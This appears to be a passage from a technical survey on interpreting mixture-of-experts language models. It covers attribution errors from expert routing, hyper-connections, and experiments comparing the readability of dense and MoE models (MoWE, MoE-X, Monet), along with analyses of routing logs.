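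Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, measured how often replacing experts changes which experts later layers select. They gave multiple-choice questions to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B, which both run eight experts per layer. In each edit, they replaced one selected expert in each of two or three layers, at the last position of the prompt. They then measured the change in the gap between the logit of the reference answer and that of its strongest competitor. At least one later layer changed its selection in 91.5% of edits on Qwen and 83.5% on Gemma. The edits started at layer 28 in Qwen and layer 18 in Gemma, so earlier edits might cause even more changes because more routers come after them.

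For 24 questions, they ran each edit twice, once with live routes in the later layers and once with frozen routes. They also predicted each result from gradients and second derivatives, taken at five points on the way from the original expert's output to the replacement's.

| Average in logit units | Qwen3.6, live | Qwen3.6, frozen | Gemma4, live | Gemma4, frozen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Size of the measured effect | 0.108 | 0.098 | 0.401 | 0.372 |
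| Error of the gradient-based prediction | 0.055 | 0.0002 | 0.122 | 0.0014 |

The prediction was almost perfect with frozen routes, but with live routes its error was about half the size of the average effect on Qwen and nearly a third on Gemma. This is strong evidence that switching experts causes the error, since everything else in the model could still respond in both versions.

For a single edit, a frozen-route result can be a poor substitute for a live one, even though freezing the route shrinks the average effect in the first row by less than a tenth. The live and frozen results for the same edit differed by 0.058 on average on Qwen, more than half the typical effect, and by 0.123 on Gemma. Some effects grew and others shrank, so the differences mostly cancelled out in the average.

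More sampling points don't help. When Xu and colleagues went from five points to 20 on a subset of the edits, the error on Qwen fell from 0.05692 to 0.05691. They explain why with a short formula. If f(t) is the logit gap when the edit is a fraction t complete, then:

f(1) − f(0) = ∫ f′(t) dt + the sum of the jumps

Sampling more points improves the estimate of the integral, but the jumps are a separate term. A smooth model has no jumps, and going from five to 20 points would reduce the upper bound on this method's error by a factor of 16.

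The paper's method estimates the missing term. It records the router scores and the outputs of candidate experts in the original run, including those the router didn't select. It uses these to approximate the result of an edit twice, once with live routes and once with frozen routes, and adds the difference to the gradient-based prediction. This reduced the error by 60–63% on Qwen and 22–47% on Gemma, depending on the set of questions. The method currently takes more computation than making the edits and running the model, so for now it is more useful for confirming the cause of the error than for saving computation.

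Live-route effects also aren't additive. Xu and colleagues measured the effect of each replacement separately, then used the sums to predict which five of 32 combinations would have the largest effects. On Qwen, they identified 69% of the correct combinations. Direct shares add up to the logit, but live-route effects need not, because two replacements together can make the router switch experts when neither would alone.

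### Integrated gradients, relevance propagation and Shapley values

The same jumps affect methods that trace an output back to the input tokens. The simplest multiplies each input by its gradient. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that researchers have rediscovered this method under the name attribution patching, and that it is equivalent to integrated gradients with one step.

Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from a neutral input, such as all-zero embeddings, to the real embeddings. It adds up each token's gradients along the way and multiplies the result by the distance the token's embedding has moved. For a smooth model, the token scores sum exactly to the change in the logit, a property called completeness. In an MoE model, the path can cross many routing boundaries. For example, when B's affinity falls from 0.60 to 0.57, the gradients add up to a drop of 0.008 in the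 logit by the time it reaches the boundary at 0.58. Below that boundary, B doesn't run and its gradient is zero, so the method accounts for only 0.008 of the total drop of 2.11.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, tested integrated gradients on OLMoE with 60 short questions. When the router chose experts again at every step along the path, the scores missed the logit change by a median of 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When Nguyen froze the experts selected for the real input and let only the gate weights vary, the error fell steadily, from 37% with 50 steps to 17% with 200. Smaller trials on Mixtral and an older Qwen model also gave large, erratic errors when the router chose at every step, though freezing the experts didn't bring the error close to zero in those models either.

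Freezing the routes removed nearly all the error for Xu and colleagues but not for Nguyen, probably because Nguyen's path is longer. Xu and colleagues changed a few expert outputs at one position, whereas Nguyen's path runs through the entire network from an input that no real text produces. Nguyen also used 16-bit numbers, which are less precise than the 32-bit numbers in Xu and colleagues' main experiments.

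Freezing the routing also changes what the scores explain. Near the zero input, the frozen version runs experts that the router selected for a completely different vector. The scores add up better, but they explain a function that matches the real model only at the end of the path.

Integrated gradients can identify important tokens in an MoE model even when completeness is poor, but we shouldn't read a score as the number of logits that a token contributed. When Nguyen deleted tokens in the order of their live-route scores, the target logit fell faster than with random orders for 91% of the targets. In the reverse test, which adds tokens back, the scores beat random orders for 78%. The size of the completeness error was only weakly related to how well the ranking worked.

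Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the logit. Its main principle, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), is that the relevance of the neurons in each layer must sum to the logit. Each type of operation has its own rule for dividing relevance among its inputs. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to attention, and gave more faithful attributions than the alternatives in tests on several models, including Mixtral 8x7B.

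In an MoE layer, the model multiplies an expert's output by its gate weight, so the method has to divide relevance between the two. *RelP* (2025) lists a "half-rule" for products, which gives each factor half. Of B's share of 0.86, 0.43 would go to B's output and 0.43 to its gate weight. The gate weight's 0.43 would then pass to the parts of the token's vector that gave B a high affinity. This is an advantage over direct shares, which aren't traced back to the router's input. But the relevance passed through the gate weight only helps explain the size of that weight, not why B ran and C didn't.

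The result also depends on when the software multiplies by the gate weight. In most experts, each neuron's value is the product of two factors. If the software multiplies the finished expert output by the gate weight, the gate weight gets half the relevance. If it multiplies one of the two factors by the gate weight first, the gate weight gets only a quarter, so the router appears half as important even though the output is the same.

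A Shapley value, a measure from game theory, is the average change in the result when a participant joins, taken over every order in which the participants could join. Shapley values use only the model's outputs, so jumps in the output cause no error, and they always sum to the total change in the result. A researcher can apply them to input tokens in an MoE model just as in a dense one. The drawback is that the number of runs doubles with each additional participant. *SHAPE* (2026) adapts the idea to experts to decide which ones to prune, and approximates the values because computing them exactly is infeasible for large models.

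For three experts, we can compute the Shapley values exactly. In the Shapley row below, we assume that the router picks the best two of whichever experts have joined, and that the logit is zero with no experts.

| Measure in the example | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct share, equal to the cost of removal with a frozen route | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0 | 1.43 |
| Cost of removal with a live route | 1.89 | 2.11 | 0 | 4.00 |
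| Affinity times its gradient | −0.24 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value with a live route | 1.25 | 1.87 | −1.69 | 1.43 |

Expert C never ran, but its Shapley value is −1.69 because it would have lowered the logit in many of the smaller combinations of experts. The direct shares and the Shapley values both sum to the logit of 1.43, but C's direct share is zero. An unselected expert therefore has a share of exactly zero only if the question is about the computation that took place.

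The third row sums to zero for any affinities and effects. Multiplying all the affinities by the same number does not change the normalised gate weights, so the affinities can only shift credit from one selected expert to another.

### Hyper-connections in DeepSeek-V4

Each block in DeepSeek-V4 updates four residual streams by the rule X_new = B X + C F(A X). *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) warns that most interpretability methods assume one stream and don't extend naturally to several. Direct logit attribution can still handle this design, but it needs one extra number per block.

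Suppose an expert in some layer has run. C distributes its output over the four streams, B in every later block mixes the streams, and the model finally combines them into one vector. All these steps work across the streams and treat the thousands of entries within a stream alike. They can therefore make the expert's output vector longer or shorter, but can't change its direction. Their combined effect is to multiply the vector by a single number:

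κ = a · B_last · … · B_next · C

Here a stands for the four weights the model uses to combine the streams at the end. The expert's direct share is its usual share times κ. All the experts in a layer have the same κ for a given token, so hyper-connections don't affect their ranking within the layer. To compare experts in different layers, a researcher has to compute κ for each layer. If the four final weights were equal, the B matrices would drop out of the formula, because each of their columns sums to one.

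The formula treats A, B and C as constants, although according to *DeepSeek-V4* each has a part that depends on the input. An early expert can change how later blocks read, mix and write the streams, and its direct share doesn't include this effect. But these changes are smooth, so they don't cause jumps the way a switch of experts does.

*How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the three maps in V4-Flash. In the last 21 of the model's 43 layers, the mixing matrices leave the streams almost entirely separate. Removing the mixing there raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 1.9%, while removing it in the first 22 layers raised perplexity by 41%. But replacing each early matrix with its average over many texts raised perplexity by just 0.2%, so V4-Flash makes little use of the matrices' ability to vary with the input.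 For rough attributions, a fixed table of B matrices may be good enough, though nobody has shown that a small change in perplexity means small errors in the shares.

Intermediate layers are harder to interpret. The logit lens projects a single vector, but V4-Flash has four streams, each with its own vector. Their average cosine similarity is about 0.40 after the first layer, so they can give four different readings of what the model is about to predict. A typical block reads from and writes to about two of the streams, and the most heavily used stream changes with depth, so no single stream is the right one to read at every layer. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) applies the logit lens to each stream separately. It also switches off one stream at a time, because streams with similar contents can differ in how much they affect the output.

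None of this depends on experts, and a dense model could use hyper-connections too. V4's hash routing, however, makes attribution simpler in the first three layers, because changing a token's vector there can alter the gate weights but not which experts are selected. As long as the token IDs stay the same, the path used by integrated gradients has no jumps from expert switching in those layers.

### Difficulties that dense models share

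Dense models have no router to cause jumps, but their attributions still involve approximations, such as treating ρ as a constant. A component whose output is perpendicular to w has a direct share of zero, but removing it can still make r shorter. The normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which increases every other component's contribution.

Attention causes a similar problem, because the weights a head uses to read from earlier positions depend on the input. *Playing the network backward* (2026) explains that these weights and the normalisation both break the conservation of relevance in transformers. Some methods therefore hold the attention weights fixed and trace only the information the head moved. They explain what the head copied but not why it attended to those positions. Fixing the weights is much like freezing a route, except that attention weights change gradually.

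Gradual changes can still be steep. An attention head may shift nearly all its weight from one word to another after a small change in the input, and a gradient taken before the shift will give a poor estimate of it. Using enough sampling points will fix this in a dense model, but the number needed may be too large to be practical.

Attention can also involve hard choices. V4's attention selects which compressed blocks of earlier text to read, and a dense model that used the same kind of attention would have jumps too.

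Removal is ambiguous in dense models too. A dense layer never runs without one of its neurons during training, so a researcher has to decide whether to set the neuron to zero, to its average or to its value on another text. A mixture-of-experts layer, however, normally runs without some of its experts. Live-route removal, where the router picks a replacement, keeps the usual eight experts running, but removal with a frozen route leaves seven, which never happens in ordinary use.

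Some of the largest disagreements between attributions come from choices unrelated to routing. Nguyen found a correlation of only 0.57 between the ranking of prompt tokens for an answer's logit and the ranking for its log-probability. Allowing the model's own earlier output to receive a share of the attribution mattered about as much. That output got 29% of the total, compared with 25% for the user's question. Nguyen ran these tests on an MoE model, but the same choices arise with any model that generates text token by token.

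Researchers can use the router's scores in an MoE model to see where gradients may be unreliable, a check that dense models don't offer. The scores show how close each expert selection was, and reading them takes almost no computation. If the gaps along a route are wide compared with the change a researcher wants to study, gradients are no less reliable than in a dense model. If any gap is narrow, it is safer to make the change and run the model again.

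## Models trained side by side to compare readability

We can learn little about routing by comparing Mixtral with Llama, because they also differ in training data, size and much else. A cleaner experiment is to train a dense model and an MoE model on the same data, changing only the feed-forward layers. Several groups have done this with small models. The MoE model was easier to read in some experiments and harder in others, mostly because the groups tried to read different parts of the model.

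### Toy models that compress made-up features

The smallest experiments involve no language at all. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* extends the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, which squeeze a list of features into fewer dimensions and then try to restore it. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Most of the numbers can be zero, and the rest lie at random between 0 and 1. An expert multiplies x by a matrix W to get a hidden vector h with m dimensions, then uses the same matrix to restore the list:

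h = W x

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The dense model has one weight matrix, while the MoE model has one per expert and a router that selects the top k experts. Training minimises the squared error of the restored list, counting errors on the important features more heavily.

In one comparison, both models received 20 features and each had six hidden dimensions in total. The dense model used all six for every input and stored ten features. The MoE model had three experts with two dimensions each, ran one expert at a time and stored eight features. Any feature in the dense model could interfere with any other, but features in the MoE model overlapped only within an expert, because each expert has its own hidden dimensions.

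To measure superposition, the paper counts features per dimension. When a model stores a feature in full, the feature's column in W has a length of about 1, so the sum of all the squared entries, ‖W‖², is roughly the number of stored features. Dividing by m gives the features per dimension, and a value above 1 means superposition. Ten features in six dimensions give about 1.7. For an MoE model, the formula combines the experts:

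(1/k) Σ pₑ ‖Wₑ‖² / m

Here pₑ stands for how much the router uses expert e.

A larger test had 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions. The researchers either kept the dimensions together in a dense model or divided them among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense model had the most features per dimension. This ratio fell as the number of experts increased, and it tended to stay near 1 in the MoE models. All three MoE models had 20–25% of their experts active, so this trend concerns the number of experts, not the routing sparsity credited in the paper's abstract.

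The formula may exaggerate the trend. The paper describes pₑ both as the probability that the router uses an expert and as the expert's average gate weight. Probabilities of use add up to k, so dividing by k gives an ordinary average. Gate weights add up to 1, so dividing by k would cut the 20-expert model's score to a fifth, because k = 5, even if superposition stayed the same. This problem can't affect the four-expert model, which runs one expert at a time, and that model still had fewer features per dimension than the dense model.

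The dense model restored the features more accurately at every level of sparsity. Its error was about 0.03 to 0.08 lower, though the gap shrank as the number of experts grew. Superposition let it store more features, and it also used all 20 dimensions for every input, while the MoE models used four or five. In even smaller models, with two or three features, the researchers matched the active dimensions instead. Adding experts to these models lowered the average error, and the experts generally had less superposition than the dense model. Whether more readable toy models are less accurate therefore depends on whether the researchers match total or active dimensions.

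Routing alone didn't guarantee that an expert would store any feature free of superposition. Of 1,000 experts from 100 toy models with ordinary random starting values, 461 stored none.

The paper calls models with less superposition "more monosemantic", but less superposition doesn't guarantee that each neuron stands for one concept, and the paper doesn't test for this. The made-up features also occur independently of each other, unlike topics in real text, so the toy models can't be used to test Lasy and colleagues' expectation that routers send unrelated topics to the same expert.

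### One list of features for two language models

In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) used text instead of made-up features. They trained a dense model and an MoE model, both with five layers and the same number of active parameters, on a billion tokens of scientific papers, code and simple stories. They then trained a crosscoder on the output of the third layer. A crosscoder is a kind of SAE that describes two models with a single list of features. Each feature has one activation for a given text but two output vectors, one per model. If the vector is long for the dense model and close to zero for the MoE model, the feature belongs to the dense model only.

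The crosscoder found 18,940 shared features, 3,226 that only the dense model had and 910 that only the MoE model had. The MoE-only features were active more often than the shared ones, and the dense-only features were active less often than the shared ones. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the MoE model has more specialised features. The activation rates seem to conflict with that conclusion, because a feature for a narrow topic should rarely be active.

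They didn't examine what any of the features meant, and the method didn't work well on two separately trained models. Some features that it classed as shared had vectors pointing in opposite directions in the two models. The concepts may still be the same, since separately trained models have no reason to use the same directions, but there is no simple way to check that a "shared" feature really is shared. The counts are weak evidence about which model is more readable.

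### Readable neurons and readable output coordinates

Researchers can look for concepts in two parts of a feed-forward layer: the neurons in the middle of the layer, and the output coordinates, which are the numbers in the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) compared the output coordinates of a dense model, a standard MoE model and a new design, MoWE.

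In a standard MoE layer, every expert writes to all the output coordinates, and the layer adds up the results. In MoWE, each expert still reads the token's whole vector but writes only to coordinates of its own. The language models in this experiment have 768 output coordinates, and the MoWE layers have 768 experts, so each expert produces a single number:

yₑ = gₑ uₑ(x) if the router selects expert e, and 0 otherwise

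Here uₑ(x) is the number that expert e computes from x. Each expert has only eight neurons, and the router selects 38 experts per token. The standard MoE model has the same number of experts, neurons per expert and experts selected per token. All three models have 19 layers and were trained on 10 billion tokens, half scientific text and half code. They need nearly the same computation per token, though the standard MoE model needs about 3% more than the others.

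To score a coordinate, the researchers collected passages in which it was strongly active. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, wrote a description from the top 20 passages and then rated how well the description fitted the next 20. The average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, is r. A vague description can fit almost anything, so the judge also rated the same passages against a description of a different coordinate from the same layer, which gives q. The final score is:

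specificity = (r − q) / (1 − q)

A coordinate scores 0 if its own description fits no better than a borrowed one, and 1 if its own description fits perfectly.

| | Dense | Standard MoE | MoWE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Total parameters (millions) | 103.5 | 363.7 | 274.2 |
| Evaluation loss (lower is better) | 2.452 | 2.220 | 2.417 |
| Rating of own description, r | 0.573 | 0.630 | 0.601 |
| Rating of borrowed description, q | 0.317 | 0.495 | 0.162 |
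| Specificity | 0.375 | 0.268 | 0.523 |
| Specificity after a random rotation | 0.375 | 0.289 | 0.384 |

The standard MoE model predicted text best by a wide margin and had the least readable output coordinates. Without the correction for vague descriptions, they would have scored as the most readable. More than half of the passages that activated its coordinates most strongly were code, so a broad description of code fitted many coordinates about equally well.

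The researchers trained each design twice but judged only one copy of each, so the 95% confidence interval for the gap between the dense and standard MoE models, 0.03 to 0.18, doesn't include variation between training runs. An earlier experiment with ten-layer models, 512 coordinates wide, supports the ranking. Specificity was 0.388 for the dense model and 0.193 for the MoE model, based on 100 coordinates from one layer of each.

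The last row of the table gives a baseline for these scores, using a random rotation that mixes the coordinates into arbitrary new ones without losing information. In the dense and standard MoE models, the original coordinates were no more readable than the rotated ones. This is unsurprising, because the layer's output is a plain sum, which favours no set of axes over another. The nonlinear function, however, acts on each neuron separately, which makes concepts somewhat more likely to line up with neurons.

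### Why both results can hold

MoE models showed less interference in the toy experiments, but Mankash and colleagues found that the coordinates of an MoE model were harder to read. These results concern different parts of the model. The toy experiments measure overlap in the hidden dimensions, where each expert has its own space, while the specificity score applies to the output, where all the experts write to the same coordinates.

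Suppose one expert has a neuron for angles that writes the vector (0.6, 0.8), and another has a neuron for semicolons in code that writes (0.8, −0.6). Each neuron stands for exactly one concept, and there is no superposition because the two vectors are perpendicular. But the first output coordinate responds to both concepts, rising by 0.6 when a text mentions angles and by 0.8 when it contains semicolons. This happens even if the router never selects the two experts for the same token.

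Mankash and colleagues show the same thing in general. If we list the values of all the neurons, with zeros for the experts that didn't run, each expert has its own section of the list. A single wide matrix then turns the list into the output of a standard MoE layer, mixing concepts that may have been separate in the list.

This may also explain why the standard MoE model did worse than the dense one, though nobody has tested this explanation. Over many texts, any of the 6,144 neurons in one of the standard MoE model's layers can contribute to a given output coordinate. Only 455 can in the dense model, which has a narrow feed-forward layer, and only eight can in MoWE.

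A separate experiment used data generated from 32 known causes, which were hidden from the models. Each example's cause determined the likely values of 256 input bits and 128 target bits, and the models had to predict the target bits from the input bits. All three designs got 97.8% of the target bits right. The choice of experts gave nearly as much information about the cause in the standard MoE model as in MoWE, 2.97 and 3.01 nats out of a possible 3.47. But individual output coordinates were more closely tied to single causes in MoWE. The standard model's output coordinates mixed causes that its router had learned to separate.

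Someone explaining an output can calculate an expert's direct share of a logit even if its individual coordinates are unreadable, because that share depends on the expert's whole output vector. A researcher can also look for readable directions that don't line up with the coordinates. An SAE that Mankash and colleagues trained on the dense model's layer outputs found features with a specificity of 0.489, close to MoWE's 0.523 without an SAE. They didn't train one on the standard MoE model, so its output may contain directions that are just as readable.

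The researchers also tested whether MoWE's readable coordinates affect its predictions. After "A right angle is 90", MoWE gives "degrees" a probability of 0.715. They picked four active coordinates whose descriptions, written beforehand, concerned numbers and measurements. Setting all four to zero lowered the logit for "degrees" by 1.79, whereas 95% of random groups of four active coordinates from the same layers lowered it by less than 0.15. But the probability fell only to 0.670. If the logits of competing tokens had stayed the same, it would have fallen to about 0.30, so those logits must have dropped too, by about 1.6 overall. The four coordinates clearly affect the output, but most of their effect isn't specific to "degrees".

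### Changing the experts and the router: MoE-X

MoWE makes the output easier to read, while Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) tried to make the neurons easier to read in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*. Their tests on dense models suggested that neurons are more interpretable when a layer has many of them and few are active at once. An MoE layer has many neurons, but almost all the neurons inside a selected expert are active. Their design, MoE-X, reduces this activity in two ways.

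The first change is to use ReLU in the experts. Unlike the smooth functions in most current models, ReLU switches a neuron off whenever its input is negative. With both changes, about 166 of the 4,096 neurons in the two selected experts were active on average, compared with about 4,091 when a smooth function was used instead of ReLU.

MoE-X also replaces the usual router with one that selects the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons. Running every expert to count them would defeat the purpose of routing, so the router estimates the number from the mean and spread of each expert's input weights. It assumes that the inputs to an expert's neurons are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, both of which depend on the token. The expected share of active neurons is then Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If μ/σ is −1 for one expert and 0 for another,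 the estimates are 16% and 50%, so the router selects the first expert over the second. The choice of expert in MoE-X therefore indicates expected activity rather than subject matter.

Yang and colleagues tested the design on chess, where they could check neurons against the actual board position instead of relying on a language model's judgment. Their models predict the next character in the written record of a game. At any point, 768 yes-or-no properties describe the board, such as whether there is a white knight on f3. The coverage score is the average, across these properties, of the best F1 score any single neuron achieves. F1 combines the share of a neuron's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it detects. The reconstruction score measures how well the whole board can be recovered using only neurons that are right at least 95% of the time when they signal a property.

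| Chess model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dense | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, with further training | 0.377 | 0.674 |
| Dense, with ReLU | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Standard MoE | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X, trained from scratch | 0.398 | 0.657 |
| MoE-X, started from a trained dense model | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The standard MoE model had more readable neurons than the dense one, the opposite of the ranking for output coordinates. But Yang and colleagues matched the models on active parameters, so the MoE models had 16,384 neurons in the tested layer and the dense model had 4,096. Coverage is calculated from the best neuron for each property, and a larger pool is more likely to contain a good one even if routing contributes nothing else. In their preliminary tests, a dense model with 8,192 neurons per layer reached a coverage of 0.53, higher than any MoE model in the table.

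Most of MoE-X's advantage over the standard MoE model comes from ReLU. Adding ReLU alone raised the reconstruction score from 0.734 to 0.829, while adding the new router alone raised it only to 0.740. In the dense model, ReLU lowered both scores, so it doesn't help every model.

The best result also depends on starting from a trained dense model, whose weights the researchers copied into the experts before continuing training. The fair comparison is with the dense model that received the same further training, and MoE-X still scored clearly higher on reconstruction, with 0.840 against 0.674. When trained from scratch, MoE-X had slightly higher coverage than the further-trained dense model and slightly lower reconstruction.

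Yang and colleagues think it is unfair to compare models trained from scratch, because each expert is trained on only a quarter of the data when the router selects two of eight. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) found a similar effect on prediction. With 10 million active parameters, MoE models did worse than dense ones after 200 million training tokens but better after 4 billion. Readability may also take time to develop, since coverage in a dense chess model kept rising after the loss had levelled off. A single comparison at a fixed number of training steps could therefore underestimate how readable an MoE model would become.

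MoE-X predicted ordinary text only slightly less well than a standard MoE model. On a collection of web pages, the smaller version of MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.4, compared with 18.4 for the standard MoE model and 22.8 for a dense model, though the dense model had only 124 million active parameters and the MoE models had 180 million. A language model wrote descriptions of 1,000 neurons and then used them to predict which passages would activate each neuron. Its predictions were about as accurate for MoE-X as for SAE features from the dense model. MoE-X reaches this accuracy without a second network, whereas running the dense model with its SAE in place raised its perplexity from 22.8 to 31.6.

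### Changing the number of experts: Monet

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) argued that experts were unreadable because there were too few of them, so their design, Monet, has 262,144 experts in every layer.

Storing that many separate networks would take too much memory, so Monet assembles them from parts. In one version, each layer has 512 first halves, which read the token's vector, and 512 second halves, which write the output. Expert (i, j) combines first half i with second half j:

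Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ f(Uᵢ x + bᵢ) + cⱼ

Combining 512 first halves with 512 second halves gives 262,144 experts. Because experts share these halves, the number of parameters grows only with the square root of the number of experts. But expert (32, 49), for example, has the same first half as 511 other experts and the same second half as another 511. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, each first half has 16 neurons, so all the experts in a layer depend on only 8,192 neurons. Another version of the model splits each expert lengthwise instead.

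Park and colleagues trained Monet models with 850 million to 4.1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, alongside dense models of similar total size. On eight benchmarks, the two versions of the largest Monet model averaged 50.3% and 51.1%, compared with 52.0% for the dense model. Monet doesn't save computation the way other MoE models do, because it computes every expert half for every token and gives the unselected ones a weight of zero. The 1.4-billion-parameter model needs 8% more computation than its dense counterpart when each group of four layers shares one routing decision, and would need 29% more if every layer had its own.

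The evidence for readable experts comes from examples and removal tests. In one model, an expert responds to US states, and another responds to "Bay" in "Bayesian" but apparently not in "Bay Area", which a different expert responds to. For the removal tests, the researchers assigned an expert to a subject if the router used it at least twice as much for that subject as for any other. In a version of Monet trained on code, removing the Python experts lowered the share of Python problems the model could solve within 100 attempts by 30.6 percentage points, compared with an average drop of 1.1 points in five other programming languages. No expert in OLMoE, a standard MoE model, met the criterion for any of 14 academic subjects.

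These results show that groups of thousands of experts correspond to broad subjects, which is weaker than showing that each expert has one meaning. Park and colleagues also asked a chat version of Monet to describe its own experts. For an expert that responds to the word "cartilage", the model produced descriptions such as a thin, protective membrane around living tissue. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't measured the accuracy of such descriptions.

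In the chess tests by Yang and colleagues, Monet did worse than the dense model. Its two versions scored 0.312 and 0.283 on coverage, and 0.528 and 0.482 on reconstruction. The researchers suspect that sharing halves between experts prevents the experts from specialising independently. However, they scored neurons, whereas the claim for Monet is about experts, each of which combines two halves. Experts that share a half also share its neurons, so a neuron can respond to several concepts even if each expert has a clear role. This result is evidence against readable neurons in Monet but doesn't settle whether its experts are readable.

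### How large these models are

Nobody appears to have trained a matched pair of models, or any of these redesigned ones, at the size of current open models. The largest model in these experiments, Monet, has 4.1 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-V3 has over 160 times as many. Monet was also compared with a dense model rather than a standard MoE model trained on the same data. Among the experiments that trained all three kinds of model on ordinary text, the standard MoE model in the MoWE comparison had 364 million parameters, and the larger version of MoE-X had eight experts and was based on a dense model with 354 million parameters.

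The small models also differ from DeepSeek-V3 in design. An expert in the MoWE comparison has eight neurons, while one in DeepSeek-V3 has 2,048, and none of the papers describes a shared expert like the one in DeepSeek-V3. Results about tiny experts may not apply to large ones, which each have room for many concepts.

It isn't clear whether the redesigned models would remain competitive if built at full size. MoWE overtook its dense counterpart only after about 5.5 billion training tokens. With the token's vector widened from 768 to 1,024 numbers, MoWE's loss was still 0.32 higher than the dense model's after 3 billion tokens, though it was improving faster. DeepSeek-V3's vector is much wider, at 7,168 numbers.

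Evidence about larger MoE models therefore has to come from already released models. Herbst and colleagues found that neurons in the experts of such models are less polysemantic than neurons in dense networks. This agrees with the chess results for standard MoE models, but the comparison did not control for training data.

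## What routing records show about experts

The software that runs an MoE model can log which experts each token used. These logs take almost no effort to collect, so researchers have used them to look for experts with a recognisable role. They found that a text's topic affects which experts run, but they found hardly any experts that handle only one topic.

### Topics in the logs

A common method is to run labelled text through the model and compare how often each expert runs for each label. Several groups have used the Pile, a public collection of text from sources such as GitHub, ArXiv and PubMed. An expert's preference for a source is:

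p(source | expert) / p(source)

An expert's preference for a source is the source's share of the expert's tokens divided by its share of all tokens, so a value of 1 means no preference. Suppose GitHub supplies 8% of the text and an expert has a preference of 3 for it. Then 24% of the expert's tokens come from GitHub and 76% come from elsewhere, so calling it the code expert would be misleading.

According to Lasy and colleagues, Mistral AI's researchers found in 2024 that routing in Mixtral varied little between text sources, and concluded that it followed syntax more closely than topic. Lasy and colleagues repeated the analysis with about 10 million tokens from 16 sources on gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that runs four of 32 experts in each of its 24 layers. If the sources were equally large, an expert that processed tokens from only one of them would have a preference of 16 for that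 source and 0 for the rest, while a preference of 1 would mean the source made no difference. Some experts had strong preferences for GitHub or ArXiv, but most preferences were close to 1.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, point to OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3, which tend to route texts from different domains to markedly different sets of experts. They suspect that Mixtral is an exception because of upcycling, which builds the experts from copies of a dense model, so they all start out alike. But even in OLMoE, no expert met Park and colleagues' criterion for specialising in an academic subject. Many experts with modest preferences can together produce a clear difference between two domains, even if none specialises in either.

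The load-balancing method also affects how much expert use varies with the kind of text. While developing V3, DeepSeek compared two 16-billion-parameter models, one with a load-balancing term in its training objective and one with the adjustable biases that V3 uses. It measured each expert's load on test texts from the Pile, relative to its load under perfect balance. The loads differed more between kinds of text, such as encyclopedia articles, code and maths, in the model with biases, and this held throughout its layers. This is probably because the load-balancing term penalised uneven use within each text, which forced a text about one subject to spread over many experts. The biases are adjusted only to balance load over a whole batch. The comparison only measured how often experts ran, so it doesn't show whether their computations were also more specialised.

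### Why similar texts use similar experts

Topics can affect routing even if no expert is responsible for a topic. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick explain why with the router's own equation. If P is the matrix of the router's learned vectors, with one row per expert, then the scores P h₁ and P h₂ of any two tokens satisfy:

‖P h₁ − P h₂‖ ≤ ‖P‖ · ‖h₁ − h₂‖

Here ‖P‖ is the largest factor by which P can stretch a vector. If two tokens have similar vectors, their scores must be similar, so they will usually get many of the same experts. The paper proves a tighter version of this limit, based on the directions in which the token vectors vary most, and finds the expected pattern in five models. Two texts about tax law have similar vectors at many positions, so they use many of the same experts even if the router hasn't learned a category for tax law.

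Tokens with very different vectors can also get the same experts, because P reduces thousands of numbers to a few dozen or a few hundred scores. The paper's abstract says similar vectors are both necessary and sufficient for similar expert use, but the plots include many pairs of tokens with different vectors and similar scores.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also show how load balancing can keep a text's topic from affecting routing. In a simplified model, each token's vector is μ + ξ, where μ is the same for every token in the batch and ξ is specific to the token. If μ raised some experts' scores more than others, those experts would be overloaded. Balancing therefore pushes the router towards weights P for which μ adds the same amount to every score, so that μ doesn't affect which experts are selected. When all the text in a batch is about one subject, that subject is part of μ, and the router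 learns to select experts without using it. This fits DeepSeek's result, because a penalty applied to each text separately treats every text as a small batch.

At a finer level, the logs are harder to interpret. The researchers ran solutions to 30 maths competition questions, written by 60 language models, through three MoE models. For each solution, they listed the most-used experts that together accounted for 80% of the selections. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of experts in both divided by the number in either. Solutions to the same question by different models had an overlap of about 60%, no more than solutions to different questions by the same model. Routing therefore depended about as much on which model wrote the solution as on which problem it solved.

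Routing records for a prompt can also differ from those for the answer. The later layers of gpt-oss-20b used almost identical experts to read a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. The experts diverged once the model began to answer the question. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that the later layers were already preparing the fixed opening that gpt-oss gives its answers, whatever the subject. They found no comparable effect in a model from Baidu that doesn't write out its reasoning first.

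### Word senses and reasoning in DeepSeek-R1

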